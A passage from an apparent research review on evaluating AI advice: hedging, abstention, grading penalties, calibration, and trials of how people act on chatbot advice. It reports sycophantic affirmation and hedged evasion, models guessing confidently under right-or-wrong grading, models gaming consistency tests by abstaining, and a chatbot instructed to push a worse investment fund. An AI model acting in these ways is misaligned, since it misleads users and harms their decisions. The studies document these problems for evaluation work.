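| Presenting an assumption as something the user said | "Since you have no savings, buy the contract." | Her request |
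| Treating a preference as a requirement | Ruling out every option that leaves any risk of a bill | The wording of her request |
| Excluding an option she allowed | Comparing contracts and ignoring the inspection | Her options, and any reason given for dropping one |
| Ranking against her priorities | Recommending a contract that makes her pay the first $1,000 of any repair | Her priorities and the contract's terms |
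| Contradicting the explanation | Putting the reversal point at $1,000 and the repair at $800, then recommending the contract | The answer itself |

A grader can find most of these mistakes without knowing which option is best for her. Assumptions are often unavoidable, and the assistant shouldn't lose marks for stating a reasonable one. For example, "I'm assuming you'd have to pay someone for repairs" is fine because she can correct it.

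Hallak and colleagues also show why comparing a recommendation with a reference answer is a poor substitute for these checks. They compared seven models' recommendations with products that people had mentioned in reply to the same requests on Reddit. Only 15% to 27% of the models' picks matched any product mentioned, depending on the model and the type of product. But if someone asks for a "large and cheap" car, the Reddit users may favour size and the model may favour price, and neither is mistaken. If the model had stated how much extra space would justify a higher price, both a grader and the user could have judged the disagreement.

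Checking the facts is difficult too. The researchers examined 3,129 answers to people who had firm requirements about a car's transmission or which wheels the engine drives. They confirmed that 34 answers broke a requirement and 356 met it. They couldn't settle most of the remaining 88% from the available evidence, often because the model hadn't named an exact version of the car.

The automatic checks are prototypes and aren't reliable enough to produce scores. The check for invented facts agreed with a careful reading of the answers only 36% of the time, partly because it flagged harmless paraphrases. The check for assumptions presented as the user's own flagged 41 of 100 answers from GPT-5 and none from Claude Opus, but it only tests whether the model labelled its assumptions in the expected way. For now, a tester would need people, or a language model whose judgements people have checked,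 to compare each stated assumption with the request.

### Burying the recommendation

A tester who rewards tradeoff statements may get answers with so many considerations that users miss the recommendation. An assistant could mention the boiler's age, its service history, the contract terms, the seller's reputation and the price of a new boiler, and get credit for each one.

Research on decision aids provides some evidence that people can cope with detail. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* reports that more complex aids produced larger gains in knowledge, and that people who used aids were about 40% less likely to remain undecided. But someone deciding on a $300 contract has less reason to read carefully than a patient facing surgery, and may stop after two sentences.

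An adviser should mention a consideration only if it could plausibly take a value that would change the choice, which rules out most of them. The adviser can leave out the boiler's service history because the homeowner should buy the contract whatever it shows. Repair costs belong in the answer because they range from $600 for someone like the neighbour to $1,500 for the homeowner, and the recommendation changes at $1,000. A grader can apply the same rule by giving no credit for a consideration that couldn't change the recommendation.

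If advice gives the recommendation first, then its main drawback and one condition that would reverse it, a hurried reader still gets the recommendation.

Stating the point where a recommendation changes works less well when many things could change it. Whether someone should move to another city may depend on the job, the rent, her partner's work, her ageing parents and how easily she makes friends. An adviser who states such a point for each leaves her to do most of the work of deciding. He would do better to ask about the one or two factors most likely to decide the matter, and then make a recommendation that depends on fewer unknowns.

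## Commitment, hedging and abstention in tests of AI models

*Commitment* means naming one option as best for the person, which doesn't require confidence in any particular prediction. An adviser can tell the homeowner to buy the service contract even if he thinks her boiler will probably survive the winter. If he puts the chance of a breakdown at 30%, buying is still better for her because that is above her 20% action threshold.

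He can commit even if he is unsure of the 30%. Suppose half the boilers like hers have the original weak pump and a 50% chance of failing, while the rest have the new pump and a 10% chance. He doesn't know which pump she has. The two figures average 30%, so if she has to decide now, she should buy.

Tests of AI models can easily blur this difference because they mostly consist of factual questions, where giving an answer and being confident in it normally go together. An assistant that answered only when it was sure of the facts would have nothing to tell the homeowner.

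### Hedges that inform and hedges that protect

*Hedging* means adding qualifications to an answer, and it can be worth money to the person being advised. Suppose the adviser adds, "I don't know which pump you have, and if it's the new one you should skip the contract." The homeowner can read the label on the pump. If the pump is the old one, she buys the contract for $300. If it is the new one, she skips the contract and pays $150 on average. Her expected cost falls from $300 to $225, so the hedge is worth $75 to her.

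"Nobody can say for certain whether a boiler will fail" is useless advice, because it is true of every boiler and the adviser could say it whatever he had found out. By Bayes' rule, a phrase that an adviser is equally likely to use whatever the facts are can't change what a listener should believe about them. Such a phrase mainly protects the adviser if things go badly.

One way to find out whether a model's hedges carry information is to compare its wording with its internal confidence. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, did this for seven models, most of which write out long reasoning before they answer. Another model rated how decisive each step of the reasoning sounded, D, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated the model's confidence in the step, C, in several ways. One was to have the model redo the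 step ten times and count how many of the new versions agreed with the original. The faithfulness of the step is then

1 − |D − C|.

The models' wording often failed to match their confidence, and it didn't do much to help readers spot mistakes. On contest mathematics, QwQ-32B got 87% of the answers right and its reasoning had an average decisiveness of 0.75. On a set of very hard expert questions, it got only 11% right, but its decisiveness fell only to 0.55. Prompts that had made older models' wording more faithful mostly didn't help. The estimates of confidence also disagreed with each other, so it isn't always clear what faithful wording would have been.

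Hedging can also be a way to avoid contradicting the user. Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026) call this *hedged sycophancy* in *Beacon*. In their example, a worker who is burning out says her manager thinks working late every night is the only real way to prove commitment, and asks whether he is right. The evasive reply grants that his view has some truth, adds that many successful leaders share it, and suggests that a middle ground may be possible, without saying whether he is right.

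### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Abstention means declining to answer or recommend. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of grading AI models discourages abstention. They asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

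Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. A model that always guesses when it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits it doesn't know, and developers who select models by test scores will tend to select guessers.

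Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, covering mathematics, science, programming and other skills. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggested that admitting ignorance might score lower than a passable answer containing invented facts. They don't think adding more tests for invented facts will solve the problem, because a model that did well on those tests by abstaining would lose points on the others.

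### A penalty that sets a threshold

Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Each question comes with a stated threshold t, and the model gets 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so the model should answer when its confidence is above the threshold and abstain when it is below.

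| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 70% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.00 | 0.50 |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3. A threshold of 0 is ordinary right-or-wrong grading, which makes any guess worthwhile.

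Several Indian entrance exams penalize wrong answers, as American college admission tests once did. Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the penalty in the question and to add such penalties to the main tests developers already compete on. If a tester asks the same question at several confidence thresholds, the model's choices also reveal its confidence. A model that answers at 0.5 and 0.75 but abstains at 0.9 is acting as if its confidence were between 75% and 90%, and the tester can check whether such answers are right 75% to 90% of the time.

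Choosing t amounts to choosing an action threshold for the user. Suppose the homeowner asks, "Will my boiler break down this winter?" An assistant that puts the chance at 30% can answer "no" with 70% confidence. At a threshold of 0.5, the test rewards that answer, but if she skips the contract because of it, she is $150 worse off on average.

Acting on a "no" saves her the $300 fee if the answer is right and loses her $1,200 if it is wrong. The penalty should therefore be four times the reward, so the right threshold t for her is 0.8. This is equivalent to her 20% action threshold, since an assistant that is 80% sure of a "no" puts the chance of a breakdown at 20%.

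The right threshold for the same question can differ from person to person. The neighbour who does his own repairs planned to go without the contract, so only a "yes" would change his decision. He gains $300 if it is right and loses $300 if it is wrong, so t should be 0.5. The homeowner's sister also planned to go without, but she gains $1,200 from a correct "yes" and loses $300 from a wrong one, so her threshold is 0.2. An assistant that is 30% sure of a breakdown should answer "yes" so that she prepares for one, but a test with a threshold of 0.5 would penalize that answer.

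Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, but they think this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They prefer an arbitrary threshold that everyone can see. That is reasonable for factual questions, but the sister's case shows that for advice the threshold has to depend on what the person stands to gain or lose, and that saying "buy the contract" is better than answering "yes" or "no".

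They also admit that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. It doesn't account for how bad an error is, or for an assistant that asks a question, leaves out a doubtful detail or gives a probability. But scoring abstention as 0 fits the idea of decision value, because someone who hears only "I don't know" does what she would have done anyway.

### Answering what nobody can know

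In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice medical questions, removed the correct answer and added the choice "I abstain". The instructions presented abstaining as a matter of patient safety, but leading models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the options.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Knowing When to Abstain* and found that models abstained more safely when given an explicit option to do so. The option helped far more than altering the questions did, while larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little. The two findings are compatible, since the option can help even if models leave it unused most of the time.

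Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked twelve leading models questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. The models could give a probability, search the web or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. The experiment used 40 cases in which prices had risen about as often as they had fallen.

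The models gave a probability 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two past prices, and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of professional-looking market indicators. The indicators were real, but they don't make such short-term movements predictable.

A separate experiment with 24 cases tested whether it mattered if the figures were true. The models gave a probability 24.5% of the time with a sparse panel and 37.6% with a full one. When Aggarwal replaced every figure on the full panel with one from a different date, the rate barely changed, at 36.8%. The models differed widely. Three Claude models accounted for most of the increase, going from 1.4% with the sparse panel to 40.3% with either full panel. Four of the other models never gave a probability, and three nearly always did.

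These figures overstate how boldly the models behaved, because Aggarwal counted any probability as commitment, including one very close to 50%. A client who is told there is a 52% chance of a rise learns little more than if she were told that nobody knows. Only 7.5% of the responses to the full panel of real indicators were at least 15 percentage points away from 50%.

The models' probabilities still had an average Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by always saying 50%. When models put the chance of a rise between 55% and 65%, the price rose only 35% of the time. But the models mostly agreed with one another about each case, so one unusual market period could explain much of this.

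Instructing the models to first classify whether anyone could know the answer reduced the rate from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent reduced it only to 47.6%.

Declining was the right response in this experiment because the client wanted a prediction and the models had none to offer, but it would be wrong for many requests for advice. The homeowner has to decide about the contract even though nobody can know whether her boiler will fail this winter, and the general odds are enough to show that she should buy it. A test that rewards models for declining to predict also needs to let them make a recommendation.

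### Scoring well by saying nothing

A test that rewards caution can also be too easy to pass. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan tested whether small language models contradict themselves by asking whether a statement followed from some premises, then asking the same about its negation. A model that says "uncertain" to both questions never contradicts itself. One model had almost no contradictions but took a position on only 7.4% of the examples. Another took a position on 79.4% and was inconsistent on every example. A tester who looked only at consistency would have ranked the first model higher.

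Aggarwal ran into the same problem when training a small model to decline unpredictable questions. Three-quarters of the questions in one evaluation were unanswerable, and a model that declined everything would have beaten the target score that Aggarwal had fixed in advance. A better measure is

J = (share of unanswerable questions declined) − (share of answerable questions declined).

Always declining and always answering both score 0, and only a model that can tell the questions apart scores well.

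None of the twelve leading models declined any of the 864 answerable questions, so excessive caution wasn't a problem in this test. But the models could answer all of those questions by reading the panel directly, for example to check whether an indicator was above a certain number. The result is weak evidence of how often an assistant avoids taking a position when someone asks whether to change jobs.

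### How AI graders treat hedges

Developers often use one AI model to grade another's answers, so a grader's bias toward certain wording can affect how the graded model learns to phrase its own. *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini as a grader on 5,120 short factual answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and a mixture of Hindi and English. Half were assertive, and half began with a hedge such as "I think" or "probably".

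When the grader saw one answer at a time along with the correct answer, the hedges made no difference. It judged 99.8% of both kinds correctly. Its behaviour changed when it had to compare two answers:

| The two answers | Grader chose the assertive answer | Grader chose the hedged answer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged one correct, assertive one incorrect | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

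The grader almost never preferred a wrong answer because it sounded sure. But when two answers have the same content, the one without the hedge does better, whether the content is right or wrong. Training a model on these comparisons would teach it to leave out "I think" even when it had good reason to be unsure.

The evidence on single answers is mixed. Datta and Baitalik cite an earlier test, EMBER, in which AI graders marked down hedged answers in both kinds of grading. Their own pilot, with 80 answers, also seemed to show a large penalty for hedging, but much of that apparent penalty came from awkward Hindi phrasing that the grader could misread. The final result covers only one grader and short factual answers, for which people usually want a plain statement.

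AI graders may also score hedges that avoid the question too highly. Beacon had twelve models, many of them now old, choose the better of two replies to each of 420 requests, one well reasoned and the other written mainly to please the user. Pandey and colleagues found that hedged sycophancy was one of four recurring patterns in the cases where models disagreed with human judges. A grader might therefore mark down "I think you should buy the contract" for its first two words, yet give a high score to a smooth reply that never tells the homeowner what to do.

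### Judging a text by the forecasts of its readers

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging a text by what its readers come to believe. This can show whether a hedge is useful, which counting phrases like "I think" can't. A reader of text z later faces a related question x and makes a forecast f(x, z), which gives a probability for each possible answer. The model is *linguistically calibrated* for that reader if her forecasts are calibrated. For example, answers she considers 70% likely should be correct about 70% of the time.

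For training, they reward the model with the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the answer that turned out to be right:

R = log f(x, z)_y,

where y is the right answer. This is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so it favours texts that lead readers to the true probabilities.

Suppose the homeowner's boiler has the new pump and a 10% chance of failing, and she starts from the general figure of 30%. The table gives the expected reward, calculated with natural logarithms, for three things an adviser might write. Higher is better.

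| Text | Her forecast of a breakdown | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Every boiler is different." | 30% | −0.44 |
| "It won't fail." | 1% | −0.47 |
| "There's a 10% chance that it will fail." | 10% | −0.33 |

An empty hedge scores no better than silence, and false certainty scores slightly worse. An informative hedge scores best, however the adviser words it.

Band and colleagues also argue that abstaining often withholds useful information. A model that is uncertain about a diagnosis can give the doctor a 60% probability for condition A and list B and C as other possibilities, which helps her choose a treatment more than "I don't know" would.

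The researchers had a small model, Llama 2 7B, write many answers to the same request. Another model combined these into one paragraph whose stated confidence reflected how often each claim appeared. They trained the small model to imitate such paragraphs and then applied the reward. Its texts were much better calibrated than those of models trained only to be factual, with similar accuracy, and the improvement carried over to scientific questions and biographies.

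Like the Brier score, this reward depends only on the reader's forecast and not on whether she then makes the right choice.

### Acting on a stated belief

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested the step from a probability to an action. They first asked a model how likely an event was, such as a student dropping out. In a new conversation they gave it the same facts along with the costs of the two possible mistakes, and asked for a probability and a decision. If unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to help a student who drops out costs 1,000, the model should recommend support whenever the chance of dropping out is at least

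100/(100 + 1,000) ≈ 9%.

A model can fail by changing its probability when only the costs have changed, or by choosing an action that doesn't follow from the probability it has just stated. A test that scores only the final decision can't separate these failures. The six small models in the study made both kinds of mistake. Training them to keep their original probability and apply the costs to it made them substantially more coherent, in many cases even on subjects and wordings they hadn't seen in training.

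The researchers also replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text. The correct response was to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. Trained models learned to spot missing costs, but they became worse at making decisions when both costs were given. For five of the six, the best arrangement used one model to check whether the information was complete and another to make the decision.

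Requiring an assistant to make no decision when information is missing may be too strict a standard for advice. If the homeowner doesn't mention what a repair would cost, the assistant can still tell her to buy the contract if the repair would cost more than $1,000. A test that accepts only a refusal to decide would mark this answer wrong.

Models can also ask for help instead of answering. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models that could either answer a question themselves or lose points to consult an expert. A correct answer from either source earned 1 point. With the largest deduction, even a correct answer from the expert left the model with −0.5 points, whereas its own answer could never score less than 0. The models still consulted the expert in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases.

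The models asked for help more often when they were less confident, but they responded badly to the costs. In four of the models, introducing a small fee raised the rate of requests for help by 12 to 14 percentage points. When the models were given the accuracy and cost figures, they chose the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. This rose to between 83.4% and 99.7% when the researchers calculated both expected scores for them.

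This is a practical problem for the penalty that Kalai et al. propose, because it works only if a model adjusts its behaviour to the stated threshold. You et al. cite other research in which models did adjust to such thresholds, so the difficulty may lie mostly in combining several numbers. In another experiment, a simple rule outside the model compared the expected scores and chose between the model's answer and the expert's. The rule scored 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices. A developer could similarly have a model estimate the chance of a breakdown, then use ordinary arithmetic to compare that estimate with the homeowner's threshold.

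### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), listed expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the harm from a model's errors. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision in October 2026 that organises the guidance around underlying values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists these as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The revision also drops much of the earlier advice on style.

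A model can be honest about uncertainty without committing to a recommendation. The vague reply about old boilers was truthful, and so is "buy the contract, although the boiler will probably be fine". The second reply better helps the homeowner choose, so human agency is a better reason to prefer it than honesty is.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage from the revised Spec under which the model should consider how users might respond to relevant information or consequences they have overlooked. The model may raise these points, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what someone would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. If the homeowner says she will skip the contract, the assistant can point out that skipping it costs her $150 more on average, and should then leave the choice to her.

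Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. His main new criticism of the Spec is that many of its added examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. Difficult cases are common in advice. For example, a user may ask only what a boiler contract covers, when it would be more useful to tell him not to buy one.

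## What AI advice has done to people's decisions

The tests in the last section end when the model answers. Whether the answer helps someone also depends on what they told the model, how they understood the reply, and what they would have decided without it. Researchers have begun to measure this by giving people a decision, letting a random subset consult a model, and comparing the two groups' choices. Many of the models they used are now old, so the results are better evidence of how people handle AI advice than of how good the advice is today.

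### Ten medical scenarios

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults what they would do about a medical problem at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that someone in each situation should consider. Participants read a scenario, chose a step on the scale and named the conditions behind their choice.

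Three groups used a language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or what they already knew. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models to see how they did without a person involved.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
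|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without a model as for people with one. If a third of the people with a model did so, about 47% of those without one would have. The two groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action.

The decision here is which course of action to take, and the diagnosis matters mainly because it affects that decision. By this measure, the models had no detectable decision value for people who could otherwise search the web. They made people's diagnoses worse but apparently not their choices, possibly because different conditions can call for the same response. Similarly, the homeowner should skip the service contract whether her boiler has a 5% or a 10% chance of failing.

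The trial counted each choice as right or wrong, so staying at home with a brain haemorrhage counted as no worse than an unnecessary trip to hospital. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was. Those using GPT-4o and Llama 3 leaned slightly more towards urgent care than the controls did, though this could have been chance. A score that weighted mistakes by their harm might have rated the models slightly higher.

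Bean and colleagues cite similar results for professionals. In one study, radiologists with AI help read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both did worse than the AI alone. In another, doctors using a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and the model alone again did better.

### Where the information was lost

The researchers searched the conversations for every condition that the models mentioned, so it is possible to see roughly where the correct answers disappeared.

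| Stage | Share with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model reads the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| The model talks to a person about it | 69% |
| The person gives a final answer | Under 34.5% |

The 69% is the average of 65.7% for GPT-4o, 67.0% for Llama 3 and 73.2% for Command R+. The loss of about 26 percentage points therefore came from the model not getting, or not properly using, the facts in the scenario. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the person's opening message left out important symptoms, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the model could usefully say.

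The models made mistakes of their own. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. The model correctly told one of them to seek emergency care, but it told the other to lie down in a dark room.

An even larger loss came after the model replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Random picks from the models' suggestions would have been right 34% of the time, so people were barely better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones. This is the discrimination loss from the earlier section on the value of advice.

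What users type also affects advice about money. Stanford GSB reports that in the simulation of lifetime financial advice described earlier, requests from people new to using AI for financial guidance left them nearly $100,000 behind those with more experience. Requests from women led to nearly $60,000 less wealth at retirement than requests from men. Women more often used words like "family" and "grocery", while men mentioned "portfolio" and "crypto". Choukhmane and colleagues attribute two-thirds of the gender difference in recommended shareholdings to the wording of the requests, and the other third to how the model responded when told the person's gender.

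Some of these people may have wanted safer investments, and for them less wealth isn't a failure of the advice. But it is hard to see why someone should hold a different portfolio because she has never used a chatbot.

### What exams and simulated patients missed

A developer would normally test a medical assistant with exam questions before letting the public use it. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a popular test based on medical licensing exams. For each of the ten scenarios, they compared each model's score on these questions with the results of the people who had used it, which gave 30 pairs of scores.

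The models' exam marks were higher than people's scores for naming conditions in all 30 pairs, and higher than their scores for choosing a course of action in 26. In several cases a model got more than 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The exam marks were largely uncorrelated with people's results, so a tester couldn't have corrected for the gap by subtracting a constant, or used the marks to predict which models or scenarios would give people trouble.

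The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients did better than the real participants and varied less, and their results correlated only weakly with those of the real participants. This is a reason for caution about several studies in earlier sections that tested advice on simulated users. A model playing a patient is likely to describe its symptoms in full and read the whole reply, which real people often failed to do.

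Thirty pairs of scores from ten scenarios are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Newer models might do better, for example by asking about missing symptoms before suggesting anything. The trial is a reason to test that with people, since the older models' exam marks had also looked good enough.

### Personal advice, two weeks later

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, studied advice on people's real problems, whereas participants in the medical trial were acting out a scenario. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people, chosen to be representative of the UK, talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group of about one in nine participants talked about hobbies and interests instead.

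Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot nobody had told to give advice. The difference of 16 percentage points is a better measure of the chatbot's influence than the 75.6%, but it still isn't a clean one, because following a tip about gardening is different from following advice about a marriage.

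The trial also relied on what people reported, and some may have remembered doing something they had only intended to do. It didn't measure what they would have done without the advice. Someone who had already decided to see a doctor would count as having followed the chatbot's advice if it then told them to see one.

Luettgau and colleagues varied the chatbot's instructions in three ways:

- They told it either to give actionable advice or to keep the advice general. This slightly changed how many suggestions it made, but had no reliable effect on whether people followed them.
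- They gave it either detailed or minimal instructions about safety, which also had no reliable effect on whether people followed the advice.
- They either gave it or withheld the person's questionnaire answers and background details. With these details, the share who followed the advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%.

Making advice sound more practical did less to get people to follow it than knowing something about them did. People were also more likely to follow the advice after conversations with more suggestions, but the researchers didn't assign the number of suggestions at random. People given more suggestions may simply have found one they were willing to follow.

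Of the people who described their problem as very severe, 62% still reported following the advice, and so did more than 60% of those whose advice had high stakes. This would be worrying if the advice were bad, but the trial shows little about what happens when a chatbot gives harmful advice, because an automatic checker flagged potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages and replaced it before anyone saw it.

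On average, the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies. Discussing a problem temporarily lowered people's well-being, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People whose chatbot knew personal details about them reported higher well-being than those whose chatbot didn't.

The lack of a lasting benefit should be interpreted cautiously for two reasons. The control group also had a friendly conversation, which may have been good for them too, and the group was small. With groups of this size, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is nearly a fifth of a standard deviation or more, which would be a large effect for one 20-minute conversation. Adjusting for how people felt beforehand would make smaller differences somewhat easier to detect.

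### Changing what people spend

Advice can change what people do without changing what they believe. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 to find out why inflation expectations only weakly affect spending. They argue that people may know prices will rise but not know what to do about it.

The researchers divided people at random into four groups. One group learned the actual rate of past inflation, another talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about what inflation meant for their spending and saving, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Most people who talked to the AI asked about their household budget, and it generally told them to cut back.

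The conversation changed how people's expectations affected their planned and actual spending. But it had little effect on their uncertainty about inflation, their explanations for it or their understanding of economic concepts. Scoring the advice by its readers' forecasts, as one method in the last section does, would therefore have missed most of its effect.

Whether cutting back was good advice depends on the household. Suppose someone expects prices to rise by 5% over the next year, and her savings earn 2%. If she will need a $1,000 washing machine next year anyway, she would save $30 by buying it now, because waiting means paying $1,050 with savings that have grown to $1,020. But if her wages will rise by less than 5%, she may also have to spend less on other things. Telling everybody to cut back is therefore right for some purchases and wrong for others, and a change in total spending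 doesn't show which was more common.

### A popular adviser with no effect on donations

The donation experiment in the first section found the opposite. People thought highly of the AI's advice but did not behave differently. Maier and colleagues entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The average was £25.80 after a conversation with ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 after a conversation with another participant, and £30.40 with no advice.

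These differences could all be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The figures are compatible with the AI having reduced donations by as much as £10 or raised them by about £1, compared with no advice.

The chatbot wrote an average of 525 words, compared with 64.5 for the human advisers. It affirmed what the person was planning to do in 87% of its conversations and never openly challenged anyone. Human advisers affirmed the person's plan in 47% of conversations and challenged it in 3%.

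When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, with no conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount in a conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. A tester who only asked the model directly would have concluded that it urged people to give everything away.

Some of this adjustment may be desirable, since how much to give depends on the person's own values. But a chatbot that repeats a person's first thought hasn't helped her work out what she values. People's initial choices strongly predicted their final ones, as one would expect if most of them kept their original opinion.

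The result also depends on what the chatbot was told to do. Maier and colleagues asked it only to advise. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI competed with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm to raise money. People who talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more from a £1 bonus than people who talked to the canvassers. People give up £1 more easily than £97, but the comparison suggests that models can influence donations when instructed to, so their lack of influence as advisers isn't a fixed limit on how persuasive they can be.

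### Confident answers to questions that models get wrong

Most of the trials so far used reasonable advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied what people do with advice that is usually wrong. Their five experiments, with 3,132 people in total, used questions that language models tend to get wrong, such as the colour of a team's uniform in a film. Participants could always decline to answer.

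In some of the experiments people chose whether to consult the AI, and in another its answer appeared automatically beside each question. The researchers generated three answers to each question in advance with a model called Step 3.5 Flash, and each participant saw one of them at random. They also varied whether participants' answers had consequences, since people with more to lose should be more willing to admit that they don't know.

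The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* gives the main figures. The right-hand column can be calculated from the other two if accuracy means the share of all questions that people answered correctly.

| | Said "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI advice | 44% | 27% | 29% |
| With AI advice | 3% | 9% | 88% |

The AI roughly tripled the share of wrong answers. Most of the increase came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer, and the rest from people who would have been right. Average confidence was close to accuracy without the AI, but with it confidence rose from 30% to 76% while accuracy fell sharply.

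Right-or-wrong grading would understate this damage, because it records only the fall in correct answers from 27% to 9%. Under the scheme in the last section, which deducts a point for each wrong answer, the average score per question would fall from −0.02 to −0.79. This larger drop is closer to the effect on a real decision, because someone who knows she doesn't know the answer can look it up.

The effect persisted when people had an incentive to be accurate. But the researchers chose questions the AI would fail, so the figures don't show how often AI advice does harm in ordinary use. A better model would get more of these questions right. The experiments do show that people didn't notice when the AI was wrong, even though they could have answered that they didn't know.

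People seem to treat an AI's good and bad answers much alike. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes Wharton School research in which people tended to adopt an AI's answers without thinking critically about them. They became more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong, and their confidence was inflated.

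### A chatbot told to promote the worse fund

An assistant might give bad advice by honest mistake, as with a wrong answer about a film, or because its owner profits from it. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested the second case with a choice between two investment funds, one of which was always better.

Participants first decided how many of 100 units of play money to invest in each of six periods. They then chose a fund. Both funds tracked the same imaginary index, but their fees differed. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3%. Someone who pays in x units per period therefore keeps, before any growth,

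(x − 2) × 0.91 in Fund A, or (x − 6) × 0.97 in Fund B.

Payments of 45 come to 39.1 units in A and 37.8 in B, so A is better. Payments of 100 come to 89.2 in A and 91.2 in B, so B is better. The index multiplies both amounts by the same factor, so luck and attitudes to risk can't change the ranking. The experiment therefore has a correct recommendation for each person that doesn't depend on her preferences, which most advice lacks.

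The chatbot, based on GPT-5 mini, had access to the fees and the amount each person was investing. The researchers told it to promote one fund, chosen at random, but gave it no arguments to use. Some people got no advice, and others talked to a human adviser who earned a £2.50 commission if the person picked a particular fund. The table shows how many people chose the better fund.

| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
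|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
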